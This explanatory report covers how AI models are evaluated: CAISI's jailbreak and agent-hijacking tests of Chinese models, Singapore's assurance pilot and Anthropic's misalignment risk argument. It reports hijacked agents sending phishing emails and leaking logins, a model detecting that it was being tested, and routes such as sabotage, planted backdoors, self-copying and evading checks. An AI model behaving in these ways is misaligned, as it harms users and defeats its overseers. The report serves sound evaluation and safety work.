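In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the tests covered 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best US model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

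In red-team tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request so that a model answers when it would otherwise refuse.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than those built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

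NIST's announcement includes both rates for malicious requests but only the ratio for hijacking. That twelvefold ratio could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%. A company might accept a 12% hijacking rate for an agent that sorts newsletters, but hardly anyone would accept 96%.

These scores are now mostly out of date. CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, though its published evaluation of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. In July 2026 it tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and on 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both covered only cyber capabilities. The most recent evaluation to cover capability, malicious requests and hijacking together was of GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model.

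### What GLM-5.2 could do

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and alter it. The percentage scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in browser software | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
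| Security puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Moving programs to another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 at translating programs between programming languages. CAISI wrote that test and keeps it private, so developers cannot have trained on the answers.

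CAISI combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, and the gap between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

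However, a single ability score doesn't show how a model's performance varies by subject. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on one science test and all three mathematics tests, but finished 199 points behind it overall because it did worse at software, security and abstract reasoning. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, which is reasonable, but a school buying a mathematics tutor would give mathematics more weight.

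### Malicious requests and hijacked agents

To test for cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It gave each model the requests without a jailbreak, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Other AI models graded whether each answer fully complied, and CAISI separately measured how much relevant detail each answer contained.

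GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests with or without jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten multi-step tasks that involved building working exploits and had no openly malicious purpose. A report on only the 30 requests would have made the safeguards look much better than they are.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of the model's willingness to answer than of how much harm the answers could do.

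The hijacking test used a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. CAISI combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions, and drew from 31 published attacks. None of the attacks it used hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran software five times to search for new attacks tailored to each model, using one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models, which are available only through their developers or cloud services.

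CAISI chose the best attack for each model on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. This avoids the common error of reporting a score inflated by luck. Suppose a tester tries 31 attacks on 20 scenarios each, and every attack has a true success rate of 10%. If the results are independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one attack will succeed in at least 25% of its scenarios, and that score would be mostly due to luck. CAISI does not mention using a separate set to choose the jailbreaks, so their reported success rates may be slightly too high.

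Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards, so there would be little public evidence about the model's safety without CAISI's work. Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found a published safety result for only 31 of 857 releases by nine companies. The companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

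### What a red-team finding must state

An approver can do very little with a statement such as "testers hijacked the agent 5% of the time". The table lists what else a finding needs, with CAISI's hijacking test as an example.

| What to state | Why it matters | Hijacking test of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Anyone can send an email, but few people can alter the model | Can plant text in emails, calendar events or documents |
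| Effort | A published attack takes minutes, a new one perhaps weeks | 31 published attacks, then an automated search for new ones |
| Number of tries | Most attackers can try again | Best published attack per model; five runs of the search |
| Severity of harm | A silly reply and a stolen password both count as one success | Partial or full completion of a malicious task |
| Safeguards | Filters may block an attack that the model would accept | Those each model would normally have in use |

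Severity is the weakest entry because a single rate combines partial and complete successes. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports severity better. Kimi K3 scored 32% on building exploits, with credit for partial progress, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The strongest US models achieved it in 20 of the 41 on average.

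The entry on safeguards should distinguish model-level safeguards, which are refusals the model learned in training, from system-level safeguards, which are separate filters a company runs around the model. CAISI switched off the US models' filters when it measured capability, to find the most the models could do, and switched them on for the hijacking and misuse tests. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, as a company that downloaded them would, so the results may not apply to people who use Z.ai's own service. The misuse results are also a lower bound on the risk, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

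Test results can depend heavily on the set-up. Anzen Research, a small auditing group, found that the provider's filter, the model's reasoning settings and the framing of the scenario each changed its estimates for Kimi K3 several-fold. Models may also behave differently if they detect a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A refusal is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use if the model detected the test.

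Even a complete red-team finding is only one part of a validation report. CAISI does not specify what GLM-5.2 will be used for, who is responsible for each weakness or when it will be fixed, and it does not decide whether anyone may use the model. A company that wanted GLM-5.2 to manage its email would have to settle all of these questions and repeat the hijacking test with its own filters on.

### From one try to many

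An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 8% | 57% | almost 100% |

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which is often false. In 2025 the US reference models complied with 8% of malicious requests. If each request had an 8% chance of working on each try, an attacker who repeated one ten times would probably get an answer. If instead 8% of the requests always worked and the rest never did, repeating a request would not help. Both cases give the same average rate, so to tell them apart, a tester has to repeat each request many times and report how the successes are spread across requests.

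An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the table indicates, while an attacker the developer bans after three attempts will do worse.

The number of tries also matters when a tester reports only whether a model ever succeeded. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated cyberattacks "at least once" in tests by the security firm Irregular. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 14% chance of completing a given scenario at least once in three attempts, and a 64% chance in twenty.

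UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in 6 and 7 of 10. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rates were 10% and 70%, an attacker would need 22 attempts with Kimi K3 to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with two with the most reliable US model. That would be a small obstacle for an attacker who could retry freely. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and on a real network the early failures might get the attacker caught.

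### What no successes can show

When every attack fails, the tester still cannot report that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent tries would all fail about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees no success in 300 tries can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate. For n tries, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and 3 ÷ n is close enough once n is above about 30.

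Some of the tests are too small to rule out much. By the same formula, a model that refused all 30 of CAISI's malicious cyber requests could still comply with nearly 10% of similar ones. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks, which puts an upper bound of 7% on its success rate. That bound applies only to similar tasks, and all 41 involve flaws in the same browser component.

CAISI's chart of hijacking by published attacks has error bars based on the standard error. The usual standard error of a 0% rate is zero whether the tester made ten tries or ten thousand, so the bar disappears when the reader most needs it. An upper bound would be less misleading. If CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 on 100 scenarios, for example, it could have reported "0%, with an upper bound of 3%".

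The larger problem is that the bound applies only to the attacks sampled, and repeating those attacks more times would not show whether a different one would work. CAISI was right to add its automated search, since the published attacks alone would have made GLM-5.2 look as secure against hijacking as any model could. Competitions can widen the sample further. CAISI worked with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers on a paper about a large public contest to invent new attacks on AI agents.

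A developer's claim that no attacks succeeded against its own models raises the same questions. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a competitor's model for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while none of the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's safeguarded models. This is good evidence that those models resist these particular attacks, but an attacker who wanted to misuse Anthropic's models would try different ones.

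### Choosing the reference models

A reference model is a known model that testers run on the same tasks as a new model so that readers can interpret the new model's score. Unlike a challenger model in lending, it isn't a candidate to replace the model being tested. On its own, DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate in 2025 could have meant that the requests were too mild to refuse or that the graders were too quick to count an answer as compliance. The US models complied with 8% of requests on the same test, which made both explanations unlikely. When a new model's compliance rate is zero, testers need a reference model known to be weak to show that the attacks can work.

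The choice of reference model can also slant a report, even when every number is correct. GLM-5.2 was 17 points behind Opus 4.8 and 36 points behind Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws. The 36-point gap is relevant to a government that wants to know how far ahead US developers are. A business choosing between products would learn more from the 17-point gap, because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

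Two weeks later the reference models changed. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The testers did not name the US models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but the gap to the top US models grew from 36 points to 44 because the reference models were stronger. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24% between the two publications, so something in the set-up had probably changed as well.

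That comparison tested the US models with their filters off, which is appropriate for judging which country's developers are ahead. Finding out which product gives more help to a criminal would require comparing the models as people can get them, with the US filters on.

Cost comparisons are just as sensitive to the choice of reference model. In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable US ones, because one US reference model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. In 2026 CAISI published its rule for choosing the reference, which makes that year's result much easier to trust. It excluded US models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text that developers charge for). Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

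### A government's interest in the result

The Commerce Department wants American AI companies to win customers, and its testers report on those companies' Chinese competitors. When NIST published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The researchers were more careful, describing their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

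The government's interest also affects what CAISI looks for. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models and to assess foreign influence. In 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Because the test was built around that party's narratives, it cannot show whether a model repeats those of another government.

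虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on the risks of Chinese AI. In their introduction, the editors argue that claims of such "security threats" are ultimately a way to lobby for suppressing China. They were criticizing the think tank, not CAISI, but the same suspicion applies to any US agency that tests Chinese products.

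CAISI can defend its methods fairly well. It says it committed to its V4 Pro benchmarks before it had the results, so it could not drop the ones on which the model did well. For both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it first reproduced some of the developer's scores to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt on the mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. It also published results that help the Chinese companies, including V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to published hijacking attacks.

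The commitment covers which tests CAISI ran, but not how it presents them. One chart in the V4 Pro evaluation shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report beside those of CAISI's benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. CAISI also keeps its hijacking and misuse tests private. This stops developers from training on them and avoids giving attacks to criminals, but outsiders have to trust the results.

Tests by other governments are therefore valuable, even when those governments are US allies. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026 and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This fits CAISI's finding, quoted by Fasano and colleagues, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

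The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment covering jailbreaks and hijacking within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days, and the testers ran only a selection of cyber tests. In three days, CAISI could probably run a fixed list of published attacks, but GLM-5.2 would have passed that test perfectly. The search for new attacks would be the easiest part to cut, yet it showed that GLM-5.2 was less secure than the closed US models.

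## How Singapore's pilot tested applications built on language models

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with no particular user in mind, but a bank or hospital that builds a product on a language model also needs to know whether the product works. Singapore began the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how outside firms could test such products. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms.

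Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders, according to AI Verify Foundation (2025). Sixteen were in use, though seven were in a trial version or open only to selected users. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the model.

The organisers did not ask to see the results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but the participants published long descriptions of their tests and almost no scores. The pilot is therefore a good source of test designs, but it provides little evidence about whether the applications work.

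### Why the application needs its own validation

Thirteen of the 17 applications used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question. Such an application can fail if the search misses the right passage or the model misuses it. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, the application gives a well-founded answer only about 86% of the time, whereas a test of the model alone would give 95%.

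Some testers therefore examined the search separately. AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025) describes how the testing firm QuantPi scored each search by the position of the first relevant passage, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. Retrieval can also add new risks. At a manufacturer, it made answers more accurate but meant the application could leak more confidential material, according to another case study from AI Verify Foundation (2025).

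Test results also depend on prompts, including the hidden instructions that a company writes for its application. The testing firm Resaro (2025) found that the same model could pass tests for hallucinations (made-up statements) in one system and fail them in another, depending on the structure of the prompt and the subject. The Singaporean bank UOB kept the real prompts for its staff chatbot confidential, so its tester had to use imitations. In AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), the participants concede that the measured performance is only a proxy for the deployed tool's performance.

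Users also do things that standard test sets don't cover. Employees at the technology arm of Thailand's KASIKORNBANK write to their insurance assistant in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai spelled in Roman letters. AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports that the security firm Vulcan ran 1,276 attacks across all four formats and succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English. Romanised Thai looked safer only because the assistant often failed to understand it. A validator who reported the attack success rate without checking whether the assistant understood the attacks would have wrongly credited the safeguards.

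An application can change even when its users and prompts stay the same. AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025) describes how engineers at a wealth manager kept improving its document search and sometimes moved to newer models from outside suppliers. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that when developers fixed one problem in a voice chatbot for medical students, they occasionally caused another elsewhere. The whole set of tests should be practical to repeat after each change, because testing only the repaired part would miss new problems elsewhere.

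A correct final answer can also hide a fault. Changi General Hospital used a language model to extract eight facts from colonoscopy reports, such as the number and size of polyps, and to recommend when the patient should return. Its tester, SoftServe, checked the facts and the recommendation separately on about 100 past reports. In AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), SoftServe and the hospital report that the recommendation was sometimes right even though the facts were wrong. Different findings can lead to the same advice, so miscounting polyps may not affect one patient's care but may matter a great deal for another's.

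### FinMate, an assistant for money-laundering investigators

Tookitaki sells software that helps banks detect money laundering. Its FinMate assistant writes a summary of each suspicious case and has a chatbot that uses internal data to answer investigators' questions. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes how Resaro tested both features.

Tookitaki chose two main risks. A factual error could lead an investigator to the wrong decision, and an investigator could misuse the chatbot, for instance to see another customer's personal information. No real client data were available, so Resaro and Tookitaki used invented cases whose facts they knew.

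| Test data | Number | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| English summaries | 200 | Cases with up to two people, three or four, and five or more |
| Mandarin summaries | 100 | The same task in a second language |
| Summaries of damaged records | 100 | Missing values, typing errors, negative ages, fields that contradict each other |
| Chatbot questions | 300 | Every tool the chatbot can use, plus attempts at misuse |

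A language model extracted the facts from each answer, and ordinary code compared them with the known facts. Resaro measured precision, the share of stated facts that were correct, and recall, the share of known facts that the answer included. If a case has 12 key facts and the summary states ten, nine of them correctly, precision is 90% and recall is 75%. Recall deserves more attention here, because an investigator can look up a suspicious date but has no reason to look for a transaction that the summary left out. To test for misuse, Resaro measured whether FinMate rejected the forbidden requests.

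The extraction step is the weak point. FinMate's answers had no consistent structure, so Resaro had to write custom code to find the facts in them. If that code missed a date, recall would fall even though the answer contained it. A validation report should give the error rate of this step, which a person could estimate by reading a few dozen answers.

Resaro and Tookitaki published no scores. Resaro wrote that its testing helped catch hallucinations and confirm that the controls on misuse were "airtight", but a few hundred questions could not establish that the controls were airtight. Tookitaki's chief executive said the work had improved the company's testing and the product's resilience, but did not say what had changed. The closest thing to a published finding is the advice that FinMate's instructions should explain how to handle odd data, which suggests that the damaged records caused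 problems.

The testing took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's. Generating the data, running FinMate and evaluating the answers cost only about 290 Singapore dollars, partly because a supplier provided the language model for free.

### AskMax, an airport chatbot

Changi Airport Group runs AskMax, a public chatbot that answers questions about topics such as check-in, transit and shops. The company was concerned about users' safety and its own reputation, and it worked with two testers, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025).

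PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, tried to make AskMax produce harmful content in six categories, including hate and illegal activities. Its software sent about 27,000 prompts and refined them in response to AskMax's replies. A language model graded each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and PRISM Eval counted a grade of 3 or more as a successful attack. To measure the attacker's effort, it reported the average number of steps needed to succeed. But there is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough, so Changi had to judge the results against its own expectations.

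Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, tested the airport's chatbot by simulating ordinary customers. It generated about 100 multi-turn conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base and checked them for hallucinations, toxic language and over-refusal, which is declining a question the chatbot has the information to answer. Without the over-refusal check, a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score.

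The hallucination grader split each reply into separate claims and looked for support for each one in the knowledge base. This checked whether AskMax was faithful to its sources, so a reply could pass even if it repeated an error from the knowledge base, such as the wrong terminal for an airline.

A hundred conversations per topic is enough to find common failures but not rare ones. In AI Verify Foundation's main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts would give 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. That is too few, because a tester using 10,000 independent prompts would still miss such a failure 37% of the time. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

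Changi planned to run a baseline test, make improvements and test again. It published neither the scores nor the improvements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the second test went better. The Guardrails team changed its priorities halfway through, after it saw recurring patterns. That was sensible if the team then measured those problems on new conversations.

The wealth manager gave one of the clearest accounts of a change in any of the pairings. It added information about each document and its validity so that staff could check the assistant's answers against their sources.

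### Checking the grader against people

The 27,000 replies at Changi were too many for anyone there to read. Most of the pilot's 17 testers used a language model as a grader (the main report gives both 13 and 14), and a validator has to treat that grader as another model that can be wrong.

UOB's tester, the accounting firm PwC, had its grader split each answer into clauses and search the source document for passages about each one. The grader recorded a contradiction if a passage conflicted with the clause, and a hallucination if it found no relevant passage. If the search missed a relevant passage, a true clause would count as a hallucination.

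PwC also tested a tool that drafts client emails for Standard Chartered. PwC turned the bank's requirements, such as avoiding words that promise returns, into a checklist for the grader. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), human experts then scored a subset of the emails by the same measures. Guardrails AI adjusted its graders over three or four rounds until they matched the criteria agreed with Changi, and reviewers then checked a sample from every topic. Neither firm published how often its graders disagreed with the human reviewers. The final comparison should use answers that nobody used to adjust the grader, just as a lender tests a credit model on borrowers whose data wasn't used to build it.

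Suppose a grader reviews 3,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. It catches 80% of the wrong answers and passes 95% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Grader passes | 40 | 2,660 | 2,700 |
| Total | 200 | 2,800 | 3,000 |

The grader flags 10% of the answers, but only 6.7% are wrong, and almost half of the answers it flags are correct. It agrees with the truth 94% of the time, but a grader that passed every answer would agree 93% of the time. A report should therefore give separately the share of wrong answers the grader flags (80%) and the share of correct answers it passes (95%).

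A tester who knows those two rates can correct the result for a new batch. The share flagged equals 0.80 times the true error rate, plus 0.05 times the share of right answers. Solving for the true error rate gives:

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75 = 6.7%

The two rates have to come from human labels, and a simple random sample contains too few errors to estimate them well. Among 100 random answers, about seven would be wrong. If the grader caught five of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. It is better to have people check all 300 flagged answers and a random 270 of the 2,700 that passed. The passed answers are included because checking only the flagged ones would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses. If people find 160 errors among the flagged answers and four in the sample of passed answers, those four represent about 40 errors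 among all 2,700, and the total is again 200. With only four errors found in the passed sample, the 95% interval for the overall error rate is about 5.7% to 8.7%.

When errors are rare, the correction depends heavily on how often the grader passes correct answers. With the same 10% of answers flagged, the estimated error rate would be 2.8% if the grader passed 92% of correct answers and 10.3% if it passed 98%. Changing the catch rate by three points moves the estimate by less than half a point. The correction also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the new batch as on the old one. A newer model may make subtler mistakes that the grader misses more often, so people should label a fresh sample after a major update.

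### A method for banks, and newer practice

Sudjianto and colleagues published a more formal approach for banks in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024). They generate test questions automatically from across an application's document collection so that no subject is left out. They then score the answers mainly with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and use cosine similarity to measure how closely two lists match.

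A similarity score is hard to interpret by itself. QuantPi used cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.8 for Unique's research assistant in 2025, and the two companies later said they could not tell whether 0.4 was good or bad without a comparable case. Sudjianto and colleagues address this by calibrating the scores against human judgements, so that a score of 0.4 might become, for example, a 30% chance that a person would accept the answer. They add conformal prediction, which uses past human labels to attach a margin of uncertainty to each automated judgement, so that a bank can send the uncertain answers to a person.

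Most testers in the 2025 pilot preferred language models as graders. A language model can apply a rule such as "do not promise returns", which embeddings handle badly because "returns are guaranteed" and "returns are not guaranteed" have very similar embeddings. But the pilot's published calibration was less exact than the 2024 method, so a bank would benefit from combining the newer graders with the older statistics. SoftServe avoided graders where it could and wrote the medical guidelines as ordinary code, which is a better choice whenever a rule is clear enough to program.

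Human reference answers can also be wrong. Resaro, which tested a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law, reported in *Grounding Legal Research* that a small change in a question could change the correct answer, and that newer decisions can supersede older cases. A grader calibrated against an outdated answer would repeat the mistake.

### After the pilot

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a permanent programme, replaced the pilot on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Participants choose a partner and have three months to finish the tests and write a case study. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, including 13 new pairings, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). Some newer case studies describe failures more openly. Vulcan disclosed that the Thai bank's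 assistant named particular shares when asked for the best stocks to buy, although its designers wanted it to give no advice.

On 18 May 2026, Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms. The country has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, which the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia expects to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Several pilot participants had asked for both.

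For banks and insurers, the more important development is the AI risk guidelines that the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued in October 2026. They take effect in October 2027. MAS's draft, released for comment in November 2025, covered generative AI and AI agents, which US bank supervisors left out of their guidance. It proposed that institutions rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it.

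MAS has also backed a toolkit developed with 24 banks and other financial institutions, according to QA Financial's *MAS sets global AI testing benchmark*. Standard Chartered and UOB took part. Before October 2027, UOB's own validators could repeat PwC's tests with the real prompts the bank withheld from the pilot.

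## How Anthropic's risk reports state the risk that remains

The testers in Singapore looked for faults that a company could repair. Whoever approves a system also needs to know how much risk remains. A motor insurer can estimate this from past claims, but an AI developer has no past catastrophes to count.

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, has published risk reports since October 2025. Each gives the company's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose, so it resembles the residual-risk entry of a validation report, except that the developer writes it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they chose the name "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk, without arguing that it met a level set in advance.

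### Ratings, probabilities, comparisons and arguments

The shortest way to state residual risk is a rating, such as "low". A busy committee can absorb it quickly, but two people can agree on the rating even when their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100.

A probability avoids that problem. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe within a year at 1 in 1,000, a government can weigh it against other dangers, and another expert can say how much their own estimate differs. But a single number suggests too much precision, because nobody has the data to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 3,000 for an event that has never happened. A range, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, reflects that uncertainty better and is still more informative than a word.

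A developer can also compare a new model with an earlier one. This works well when people have used the earlier model for a year without disaster, but small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten successive models is 30% riskier than the one before, the last is almost 14 times as risky as the original, even though no single comparison looked alarming.

In a structured argument, the developer sets out claims, gives evidence for each and shows how they lead to the conclusion. Critics can then dispute a particular claim instead of a general impression. Anthropic combines such an argument with a rating and sometimes a comparison. When it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said its risk reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but it still states its conclusion on misalignment as a word rather than a number.

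### Why safeguards do not simply multiply

Developers often defend a claim of low residual risk by pointing to several layers of protection. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the correct combined rate only if the layers fail independently. For example, two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1%.

| How the two layers fail | Harmful actions that both miss, out of 1,000 |
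|---|---|
| Never on the same action | 0 |
| Independently | 10 |
| More often on disguised actions | about 42 |
| Always on the same actions | 100 |

In the third row, 900 of the actions are ordinary and 100 are disguised. Each layer misses 4% of the ordinary ones and 64% of the disguised ones, which again makes 100 misses. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, both miss one or two ordinary actions and about 41 disguised ones. The combined miss rate is about four times what multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates would give, because the same actions are hard for both layers.

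Each layer's miss rate is 10% in every row, so a reader who knows only those rates can't tell whether the combined miss rate is 0% or 10%. To find out, the developer has to run both layers on the same attempts and count how many get past both. Layers that depend on different information are more likely to fail separately. Two layers can fail together if they share an assumption, as can two bank models or two arguments.

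### The August 2026 argument on misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July. The 186-page report deals with misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misalignment mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

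Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave). Honest mistakes do not count as misalignment. The section covers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, backdoors planted in code to help later models, a model copying itself outside the company, and interference with decisions in major governments.

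Anthropic then divides the risk by kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to believe exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, affecting behaviour across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only under narrow conditions. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm Anthropic fails to prevent.

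| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Combined with probability | Low (Claim 5) |

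The formula is correct by definition, but "very low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied without numbers, and "very low" could mean 1% or 0.01%. If it means 1% and Anthropic would fail to prevent 40% of the harm, the result for pervasive misalignment is 0.4% of the harm an uncontrolled model would do. If it means 0.01%, the result is a hundred times smaller.

Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills needed to deliberately defeat the checks Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that the models did badly in tests of these skills, such as reasoning without writing out the steps or disguising what they were doing. If Claim 1 is true, Anthropic can reasonably treat the absence of observed sabotage as a sign that there is little of it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim is probably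 true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests. Anthropic accepts that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims also fail.

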